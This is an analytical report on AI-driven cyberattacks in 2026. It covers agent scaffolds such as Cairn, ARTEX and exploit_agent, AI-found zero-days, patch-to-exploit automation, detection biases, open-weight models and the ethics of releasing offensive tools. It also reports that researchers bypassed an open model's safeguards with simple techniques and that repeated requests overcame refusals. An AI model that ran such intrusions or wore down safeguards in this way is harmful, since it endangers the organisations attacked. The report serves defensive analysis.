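Much of what the agents did was conspicuous. More than 30,000 guesses across 80 usernames in six hours is about 375 per name and more than one a second. Many login systems lock an account after far fewer than 375 guesses. But "machine speed" isn't a reliable sign of an agent, because the work on the Redis server averaged one action every six and a half minutes, compared with one every eight seconds for the intruder whose 94 actions Amazon's decoy recorded.

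Eyal Sela of the security company Gambit told Greig that Cairn is harder to predict than ARTEX because it has no built-in structure for security work. Its order of steps may well vary more, but the agents in this campaign relied on password guessing and a well-known five-year-old flaw before they found anything new, so a flexible scaffold did not stop them from using overused techniques.

Amazon discovered the attack through the open control panel, and those techniques do not seem to have exposed it. A government partner helped to notify the universities, which suggests that they may not have noticed the attack themselves. The case therefore supports the claim that the tools fall back on overused techniques, but not that defenders catch them for that reason.

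Other intruders also use Cairn. Zorz counts Amazon as the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks that used Cairn. Gambit had described a financially motivated group using it against online retailers, and Google had seen it in intrusions at American aerospace companies.

### A criminal zero-day that Google found first

The Cairn agents' own records show them finding a flaw. In Google's case from May 2026, an exploit let intruders get round a second login check, and investigators had to infer the model's role from the finished code.

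According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminal groups were planning to use the exploit on many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. The program's developer had written in a fixed exception that trusted certain requests, contradicting the rule that every user must pass the second check. The exploit worked only with a valid username and password, so the groups would also have needed a supply of stolen logins.

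Besides the explanatory comments and the invented severity rating, the script had detailed help menus and the tidy layout of a textbook example. Google does not think its own model, Gemini, was involved, but has high confidence that some model helped find the flaw and write the exploit.

Its case that a model found the flaw rests partly on the flaw being a kind of logic error that models find more easily than fuzzers and scanners do. But the script could have had the same comments and menus if a person had found the exception by hand and asked a chatbot to write the script.

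Google reported the flaw to the program's vendor and worked with the vendor to disrupt the plan. Google says only that this "may have prevented" the use of the exploit. Because no attack using the exploit is known, we can't tell from this case how it would have performed against monitoring or an unfamiliar control.

Such attackers may have little use for stealth in any case. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, explains in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortionists have to make themselves known to their victims. They find it hard to keep using a zero-day for long, so they tend to attack as many victims as possible before a fix appears. A recognisable technique matters less to an attacker who expects to be discovered and only needs to be quick.

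#### Attempts to work around the limits

Other attackers in Google's May report tried to make up for what models lack. Some experimented with an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that gives the model more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases from 2010 to 2016. This collection resembles the documents that Zhu and colleagues gave their specialist agents, but it is much larger. It could help a model recognise a known kind of flaw in new code, but Google doesn't report any vulnerability found this way. A North Korean group instead sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them.

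Attackers have also tried to make their programs harder to recognise. Google describes two families of malicious software, used against Ukrainian organisations, that contain large amounts of irrelevant code written by a model. One contains the model's comments explaining that certain blocks are never used. The other checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 separate places. This padding may defeat a signature based on the whole file, but no ordinary program needs to check daylight saving 32 times, so defenders can use the repeated checks as a new signature.

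### Exploits built from security updates

An attacker can avoid having to discover unknown vulnerabilities by waiting for security updates. An update shows which lines of a program have changed, and anyone who works out why they changed has found a flaw that still exists on systems without the update.

In November 2026 Google described an automated version of this method. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), Google found the system, which it named exploit_agent, on a server that attackers used to store their tools and had left exposed. The system watches popular web applications for security updates and compares the code before and after each one. It then infers what the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it.

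*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Comments in the code were in Russian, and stolen data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The system ran "without a human in the loop" only after a person had installed it and entered the access keys for the models it uses.

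Google also writes that the attackers had automated the "discovery" of vulnerabilities, but here this means finding flaws that the maintainers had already found and fixed. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and it resembles the task in ExploitBench, where the agents received the fix along with the vulnerable program. So exploit_agent is weak evidence that attackers' agents can find zero-days, but it matters because it gives attackers less need for them.

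How much less depends on how quickly owners install updates. Suppose that half of them do so within ten days, half of the rest within the next ten, and so on. The share of sites still vulnerable after $t$ days is then

$$2^{-t/10}$$

An attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit will find 12.5% of the sites still vulnerable. Cutting that time to one day raises the share to 93%, which is almost as good as having a zero-day.

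#### Can agents do this reliably?

AWS reports that in laboratory tests its own testing agent exploited 33 of 37 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, starting from a web address and a one-line hint. The targets were isolated copies with nobody defending them, and AWS sells the agent, but the result makes Google's account plausible.

After PHP's developers fixed two serious flaws on 21 October, people published hundreds of supposed exploits within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Anyone can ask a model for an exploit and publish the answer without trying it. An agent that runs its exploit and checks the result can discard the failures, so the useless ones reflect the people who posted them more than what agents can do.

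Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes a Chinese attacker who had a DeepSeek model choose targets and attack them automatically. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied the campaign and judged that the model did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes. The model narrowed its list to three systems running vulnerable versions, but failed to exploit them. Meanwhile the same attacker, working by hand, stole data from three other systems and ran commands on 11 more.

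This is a rare case in which the same attacker used both methods, but the comparison isn't fair because the person and the model attacked different systems. Three targets are also too few to estimate a success rate. The case does show that choosing targets quickly and breaking into them are separate abilities.

#### Noise on poorly watched websites

Otto reports that tools like exploit_agent trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, which supports the claim that AI tools attack in recognisable ways. But Google found victims' data on the attackers' server, so at least some of the attacks succeeded despite the noise.

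One of the scripts on the server deleted other attackers' webshells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder control a website. An attacker would need such a script only if they expected to find sites that others had already broken into. The owners of those sites had presumably missed the earlier intrusion, so they were unlikely to notice even a tool that was easy to detect. Success against these sites is poor evidence that the tool would work on networks with a security team.

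Google's count of zero-days used in real attacks has also risen, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. The increase is larger than chance would normally produce, and AI models may have contributed to it. But the count covers all exploited zero-days, whoever found them, and it rises when investigators get better at detecting them.

### The ARTEX campaigns

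The FBI's mid-November 2026 warning about ARTEX concerns speed and scale more than new flaws. It describes a scaffold that can turn any large language model into a powerful hacking tool and automate an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft. In some of the intrusions, getting from initial targeting to privileged access took under three hours, but that figure can't be treated as typical.

ARTEX's users have chosen very different targets. Greig lists attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, and an intrusion at ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed intruders. Amazon saw criminals use ARTEX to steal credentials in attacks on AI models and to target cryptocurrency exchanges. Because the users are so varied, the targets reflect what each user wanted rather than what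 the tool does best.

The cases were discovered in different ways. Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent Amazon's decoys requests that included the agents' working memory from attacks in progress or already carried out. In the South Korean case, the attacker had left folders open to the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that researchers found histories of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and files in which Claude had stored notes.

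Amazon's evidence fits Tracebit's test, in which ARTEX agents touched a decoy in every run. It adds a little to that test, because the agents Amazon saw belonged to real criminals and disclosed their earlier work to the decoy. But it can't confirm Tracebit's rate, because Amazon sees only the agents that contact its decoys.

A human intruder who touches a decoy reveals an address and perhaps a few commands, but an agent that includes its notes in a request can also reveal its instructions, its other targets and what it has already done. This makes an alarm much more useful to investigators. The scaffold causes this weakness, so a better model wouldn't necessarily fix it, but a developer could by limiting what the agent sends.

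Speed also depends heavily on the scaffold. In a separate case, a criminal used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in less than six hours, according to Google research reported by CyberInsider. Preparing such a campaign takes a lot of routine programming and troubleshooting, which agents can do without discovering anything new.

Anthropic makes a similar point about an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025. Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent connected the stages of the attack with little human help. A defender who looks only for unusual techniques could therefore underestimate an attack that uses only common ones.

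### Why public cases can't give a detection rate

In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist says it is safe to assume every attacker now uses AI in some way. If that is even roughly right, the published cases are a tiny and far from random sample of AI-assisted intrusions.

| Case | What the tools did | How investigators got their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate, early 2026 | Helped one intruder get into more than 600 firewalls | Server open to the public |
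| Criminal zero-day, May 2026 | Probably helped to develop an exploit | Google analysed the exploit before any known attack |
| Cairn, September 2026 | Found a zero-day and took over a university server | Control panel open to the public |
| ARTEX, South Korean banks | Attacked financial institutions | Attacker's folders open to the public |
| ARTEX, October to November 2026 | Stole credentials and targeted cryptocurrency exchanges | Agents contacted Amazon's decoys |
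| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Turned security updates into exploits | Attackers' server exposed |

In four of the six cases, much of the evidence came from a server that the attacker had failed to protect. That doesn't mean that most people who use these tools are careless. Suppose that a share $c$ of operators are careless, that a careless operator's campaign becomes public with probability $a$, and that a careful operator's does so with probability $b$. The share of public cases that involve careless operators is then

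$$\frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)b}$$

If 10% of operators are careless, for example by forgetting to set a password, and half of their campaigns become public compared with 1% of other operators' campaigns, careless operators will account for about 85% of the known cases. Someone who read only the public reports would wrongly conclude that most AI hacking is done by careless operators.

Attribution, like carelessness, biases the evidence. A careful intruder who plans an attack with a model, then carries it out slowly with ordinary tools, may leave nothing that identifies AI. Investigators who find such an attack will probably record it as the work of a person. They attribute attacks to AI when they find telltale comments, inhuman speed or a log of prompts, so a sample of those attacks will always make AI look easy to recognise.

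Security companies also choose which attacks to publish. An agent that finds a zero-day makes a better story than one that guesses passwords for a week, so published cases could make the tools look more capable than they are. The companies also have a reason to report attacks that their products can detect, which could make the tools look easier to catch than they are.

These biases affect the three limits differently. One confirmed discovery, even an unusual one, is enough to show that an attacker's agent can find a zero-day, but not how often agents do so. For unfamiliar controls, there are few accounts of tools failing against a private defence, because a failed attack usually leaves no victim to report it. Amazon's account of Cairn is valuable partly because the control panel recorded failures as well as successes.

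The effect is worst for detection. A detection rate is the share of all intrusions that victims noticed, and nobody knows how many intrusions took place. Fifty noticed intrusions would mean a rate of 83% if there had been 60 in total, but 1% if there had been 5,000.

Exposed control panels could provide a better estimate, because they reveal intrusions whether or not the victims noticed them. If such panels showed that agents had broken into 20 organisations, investigators could ask each one whether it had raised an alarm before anyone told it about the attack. If five had, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. The estimate would apply only to operators who leave their panels open. They may also be less careful to avoid detection inside a network, so the rate for careful operators would probably be lower.

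## Do the limits favour defenders or attackers?

AI tools can now find unknown vulnerabilities, so the first limit no longer holds. This has probably helped defenders more than attackers so far, at least where the people searching the code can also fix it. Organisations that install updates slowly have gained much less. Some may already be worse off, because attackers can learn from every published fix where a flaw was.

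### Three views of who gains

The limits may favour defenders because software developers can search their own code and remove a flaw before anyone can attack it. CSET counts developers among the first defenders for this reason. They have the source code, can test isolated copies as often as they like, and can protect every later copy with one correction. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a study of real attacks for the security company VulnCheck, also expects leading models to help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws first. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, says he thinks code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition.

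Software companies have been fixing more flaws. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, against 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI for the surge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed only 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, but the difference is what one would expect if companies can fix their own systems faster than they can get others to fix theirs.

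The argument that these tools favour defenders depends on the tools finding unknown vulnerabilities, since a tool that finds only known flaws does little for new code. It doesn't require the tools to struggle with unfamiliar defences or attack in recognisable patterns, but it is stronger if they do, because an attacker who finds a flaw offline would then still struggle on a live, monitored network. Access to source code is a weaker advantage than it looks, because attackers can read open-source code too, and Mythos Preview found flaws in closed-source code by reconstructing it. Defenders' lasting advantages are that they can change the code and search it before release.

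The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one opening, while defenders have to close them all. IAPS argues that defenders can't keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives and face fewer barriers to automating their work. After defenders find a flaw, somebody has to write a fix, and then thousands or millions of users have to install it. IAPS also describes a lone attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026 and broke into hundreds of internal servers in under two months.

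This argument hardly depends on AI tools' difficulty with unknown vulnerabilities, because attackers can use flaws that defenders have already published. It depends on the other two limits, unfamiliar defences and recognisable attack patterns, being weak. An attacker needs only one success to get into a network, but once they are inside, the advantage partly shifts to the defender, because one alarm may be enough to stop them if somebody responds in time. If unfamiliar controls and monitoring worked well, a break-in through a single unpatched server would do much less damage.

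The third view is that the effect depends on who is attacked. IAPS expects automated attacks to exploit years of underinvestment in security, and names hospitals and public utilities among the organisations that already struggle to install fixes. The second and third limits offer these organisations little protection, because somebody has to write private detection rules and watch for recognisable attacks.

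### How slow updates change the balance

Attackers are getting faster, though sources give very different figures for how fast. IAPS cites data in which the average time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Garrity reports a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, but counts from a flaw's publication until VulnCheck lists it as exploited in real attacks, which may happen long after somebody has written an exploit. IAPS also describes its own figure inconsistently, as the time to a working exploit in one place and the time to confirmed exploitation in another.

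Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within days of its publication. An AI research agent found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Markovic reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week. The defenders' discovery gave attackers something to use against anyone who hadn't yet installed the fix.

How much speed matters depends on how often an organisation installs updates. Suppose that it does so every $T$ days, that fixes appear at random moments in between, and that attackers need $d$ days to write an exploit. If $d$ is less than $T$, the chance that the attackers are ready before the organisation has installed the fix is

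$$\frac{T-d}{T}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The table compares the four days of the BeyondTrust case with an invented 40 days.

| Updates installed | Attackers need 40 days | Attackers need 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0% | 43% |
| Every 30 days | 0% | 87% |
| Every 90 days | 56% | 96% |

The organisation that updates quarterly is the most exposed in both columns, as the third view predicts. But exposure rises most for the organisation that updates monthly, because its routine used to be quick enough and no longer is. These figures are chances of being exposed and don't measure whether anyone attacks.

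Many organisations install updates less than once a month. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed updates at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared interrupting their operations.

Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes attacks on OpenEMR, a free patient-records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, after VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it. VulnCheck put vulnerable copies online as decoys, and the first attacks arrived the next day, so a clinic that updates once a month would probably have been too late. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. Baines doesn't say that AI found the flaws, and attacks on decoys don't show how many clinics lost data.

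### What VulnCheck's figures can and can't settle

Looking at the first half of 2026, Garrity found that attackers exploited vulnerabilities discovered with AI about as often as vulnerabilities in general. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that public records attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The figure for all vulnerabilities was 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. If AI were mainly helping attackers, one might expect a higher rate for the flaws it finds. Garrity concludes that the impact has been "real but modest".

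The first problem is time, because none of the big search programmes ran for the whole half-year, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes in May. The median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation is 80 days. A flaw published in mid-May had only about 45 days to show up in the data, so more than half of the eventual attacks on such flaws would probably still have been missing.

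The match between 1.3% and 1.4% is also less exact than it looks. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the AI figure runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Garrity calculated the 1.4% differently, taking the 495 vulnerabilities newly listed as exploited over six months as a share of the roughly 35,000 published in that period. Some of the 495 were older flaws that attackers had only just begun to use. About 200 vulnerabilities were listed within 31 days of publication, which is 0.6% of 35,000. A like-for-like figure for all vulnerabilities therefore lies between 0.6% and 1.4%, and attackers may have been exploiting the vulnerabilities AI found up to twice as often as the rest.

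More fundamentally, the 1,061 are flaws that somebody reported. If attackers use AI to find a flaw and keep it secret, it isn't in the count. If investigators later catch them exploiting that flaw, it will probably enter the records without any mention of AI. The 1.3% therefore measures what attackers did with flaws that others had disclosed, and doesn't measure how many they found themselves.

In another well-known comparison, Garrity noted that Glasswing's 23,019 findings had led to only 126 published vulnerability records, one of which attackers had exploited. But the findings were candidates, most of them unreviewed, and Anthropic had reported only 1,596 to maintainers by late May. The low ratio of published records to findings therefore mostly reflects how far reviewing and reporting had progressed.

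The low yield could also support either side, depending on how many of the findings were real. If most were worthless, the danger was exaggerated, but if most were real, an attacker with a similar model could also find the many flaws that remained unfixed. Garrity's *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) describes this backlog as a growing "patch gap", with only 27 fixes released by 21 July for 1,611 findings that had a 90-day deadline. (Anthropic had already counted 97 fixes by May, including some missing from its public ledger.) Anthropic reports that more than nine in ten of the reviewed candidates proved real, which suggests that most of the findings were too, though VulnCheck questions how Anthropic counted duplicates and withdrawn findings.

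#### Later data

By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them (0.45%, with a confidence interval of about 0.05% to 1.6%). Two cases are too few to show that the rate has fallen, but there was no sign of a surge.

Google's data are less reassuring. Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, regardless of who found them.

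The table gives the monthly averages.

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, by Google's count. (Google lists far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck does, so their percentages aren't comparable.) But the harm to victims depends on the number of exploited flaws, which can rise while the share falls. If defenders publish twice as many flaws and attackers exploit 50% more, the share falls by a quarter.

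Google suggests that most of the growth came from known vulnerabilities, and that attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into exploits. This supports the view that AI favours attackers even if it struggles to find unknown vulnerabilities. It isn't proof, because AI's role is only a possibility and better detection could also raise the count.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

Much depends on whether attackers' tools find the flaws that defenders have already fixed or the ones they missed. Take an invented program with 100 flaws. Defenders find and fix 60. Attackers then search with a similar tool, which would also have found 60 of the original 100. If $k$ flaws are on both lists, the number left for the attackers to find is

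$$60 - k$$

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders and attackers each have a tool that finds 60 of them, and the defenders fix the flaws they find before the attackers search. If both tools find the same 60, the attackers find nothing. If the tools' finds are independent, the attackers find 60% of the remaining 40 flaws, which is 24. In the worst case, the two lists overlap as little as possible and the attackers find all 40. Defenders are therefore safer when both tools miss the same flaws, because those flaws do no harm until somebody builds a tool that finds them.

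Real tools fall between the extremes. In AgentCyberRange, the test on 15 web applications, each run of GPT-5.5 exploited about 18 flaws, and any two runs had about nine in common. If a defender had run the model once and fixed every flaw it exploited, an attacker running the same model once would still have found about nine others. After two defensive runs, the attacker would have found about five. Defenders who use the same model as attackers can therefore miss flaws that the attackers find, but repeating the search reduces the number they miss.

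The advantage also depends on the gap between the two sides' models. In CyberGym's search of open-source projects, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. If defenders had used GPT-5 and fixed everything it found, attackers using GPT-4.1 would have had three flaws left. With the models swapped, attackers would have had 18.

All of this assumes that defenders fix what they find. Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. At that rate, the defenders in the invented example would fix only seven of their 60 flaws. Attackers with an identical tool would then find 53 unfixed flaws, and attackers with an independent one would find about 56. With so few fixes, the overlap hardly matters, and faster fixing would help defenders most. The 12% will rise, since many of the reports were recent, but discovery alone doesn't make software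 safer.

Overlap can even hurt defenders while they wait for a fix, because attackers are likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same vulnerabilities more often as models improve. From January 2027, the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days for the rest. If outsiders had a 1% chance of rediscovering a flaw each day, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would reduce their chance of finding it in that time from 60% to 26%.

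The drawback of the shorter deadline is that if a maintainer misses it, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, when only a few might have found it on their own. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure on maintainers, promises to send a fix or workaround with its reports where possible, and will allow more time for software that is hard to update. It also makes an exception for AI findings that no person has reviewed.

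IAPS expects the zero-days that governments keep secret for their own use to lose value as more people find the same flaws. But it adds that a state with enough computing power could search for new ones on demand instead of keeping a stock.

### How long does restricted access help?

Staged access is meant to give defenders the better model first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of Project Glasswing as giving defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026).

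The length of the head start depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put their lag behind the frontier at four months on short tasks and seven on long simulated attacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, likewise found that this Chinese open-weight model from June matched the security abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

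In April, IAPS forecast that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or earlier. Z.ai announced its next version, GLM-5.3, in mid-August and released it around the end of the month, less than five months after Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

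GLM-5.3 does less well on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. Open models' lag behind closed ones is therefore shorter for writing exploits than for carrying out a whole intrusion.

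Five months is a short time for defenders. If maintainers take 90 days to fix a flaw and a hospital installs updates every 90 days, the hospital can remain unprotected for up to six months after the flaw is reported. If maintainers met a 30-day deadline, the longest wait would be four months. Staged access also favours large technology companies. IAPS noted in April that Glasswing seemed to leave out the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, whose customers are among the slowest to update.

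#### Safeguards

A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and ban them. These safeguards don't require the model to be weak, so they can protect people even where none of the three limits holds. AISI explains that they don't carry over to open models because nobody can monitor or ban people who run a private copy, users can often train refusals away, and the developer can't recall the model.

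Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested earlier open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests.

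The harm so far is uncertain. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October and thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But little more than a month had passed, and investigators often can't tell which model an intruder used. ARTEX, for example, works with almost any model.

Open models help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A maintainer can use one to search private code for flaws without sending the code to another company or needing anyone's permission. Open models are also cheaper. AISI paid $6.12 per task with the open model GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with the closed model Opus 4.6, on tasks that both solved every time. A maintainer who searches with the model that attackers are likely to use also has a better chance of finding the same flaws first.

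### Should researchers publish attack tools?

Researchers who build attack tools face a smaller version of the same decision. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 15 prototypes and found that the developers of ten had released their code or other materials. The developers of 13 discussed ethics in some form. Their most common justification, given for nine prototypes, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI. The developers of two pointed to evidence that attackers were already using it.

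Openness lets other researchers check the results, which they couldn't do when Fang and colleagues withheld the prompts behind GPT-4's 87% success rate. Happe and Cito also relay an older argument that restrictions hurt honest users more than criminals, who can get equivalent tools on the black market. They favour releasing general-purpose tools but reporting specific vulnerabilities privately first. Fang and colleagues instead judged that the risks of releasing their work outweighed the benefits.

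The papers on three of the 15 prototypes gave a different justification, that the tool was not yet sophisticated enough for real use. Happe and Cito noticed that this claim can seem inconsistent with the results. One paper reported that its tool let models complete multi-stage attacks in five of ten test networks and make partial progress in nine, but its ethics section stressed that the harm would be limited because the tool had only five exploits.

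Even an accurate statement of a tool's present limits has a short life, because users can replace the model. PentestGPT, for example, did better with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, although nobody had improved the scaffold. What matters for the decision is how much the tool adds to whatever model $m$ people will later use with it:

$$U(m) = S(m, \text{with the tool}) - S(m, \text{without it})$$

Here $S$ is the success rate. A low $S$ today is weak evidence of what $U$ will be for a future model. $U$ was 31 percentage points for the improved scaffold that Deng and colleagues tested with GPT-5.2.

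$U$ may also shrink. Mythos Preview found serious flaws with a very simple scaffold and a one-paragraph request, and if future models need even less help, an old tool will add little to them. Publishing the tool would then do little harm because it had become unnecessary, which is not the reason the three papers gave. Nobody can reliably predict whether $U$ will grow or shrink for a particular tool.

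A tool's current limits alone therefore can't justify publishing it, because the release can't be undone if those limits later disappear. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October 2026, but modified copies still circulate. The comparison with what attackers already have is a better argument, if the researchers make it using the strongest model available, not just the one they started with.

Researchers have options between full release and secrecy. Some companies that sell tools for covert security tests check buyers' backgrounds, and researchers could similarly share code with vetted testers first. They could also publish ways to detect a tool before they publish the tool. Only three of the 15 papers gave concrete advice on detecting or fixing what their prototypes exploit.
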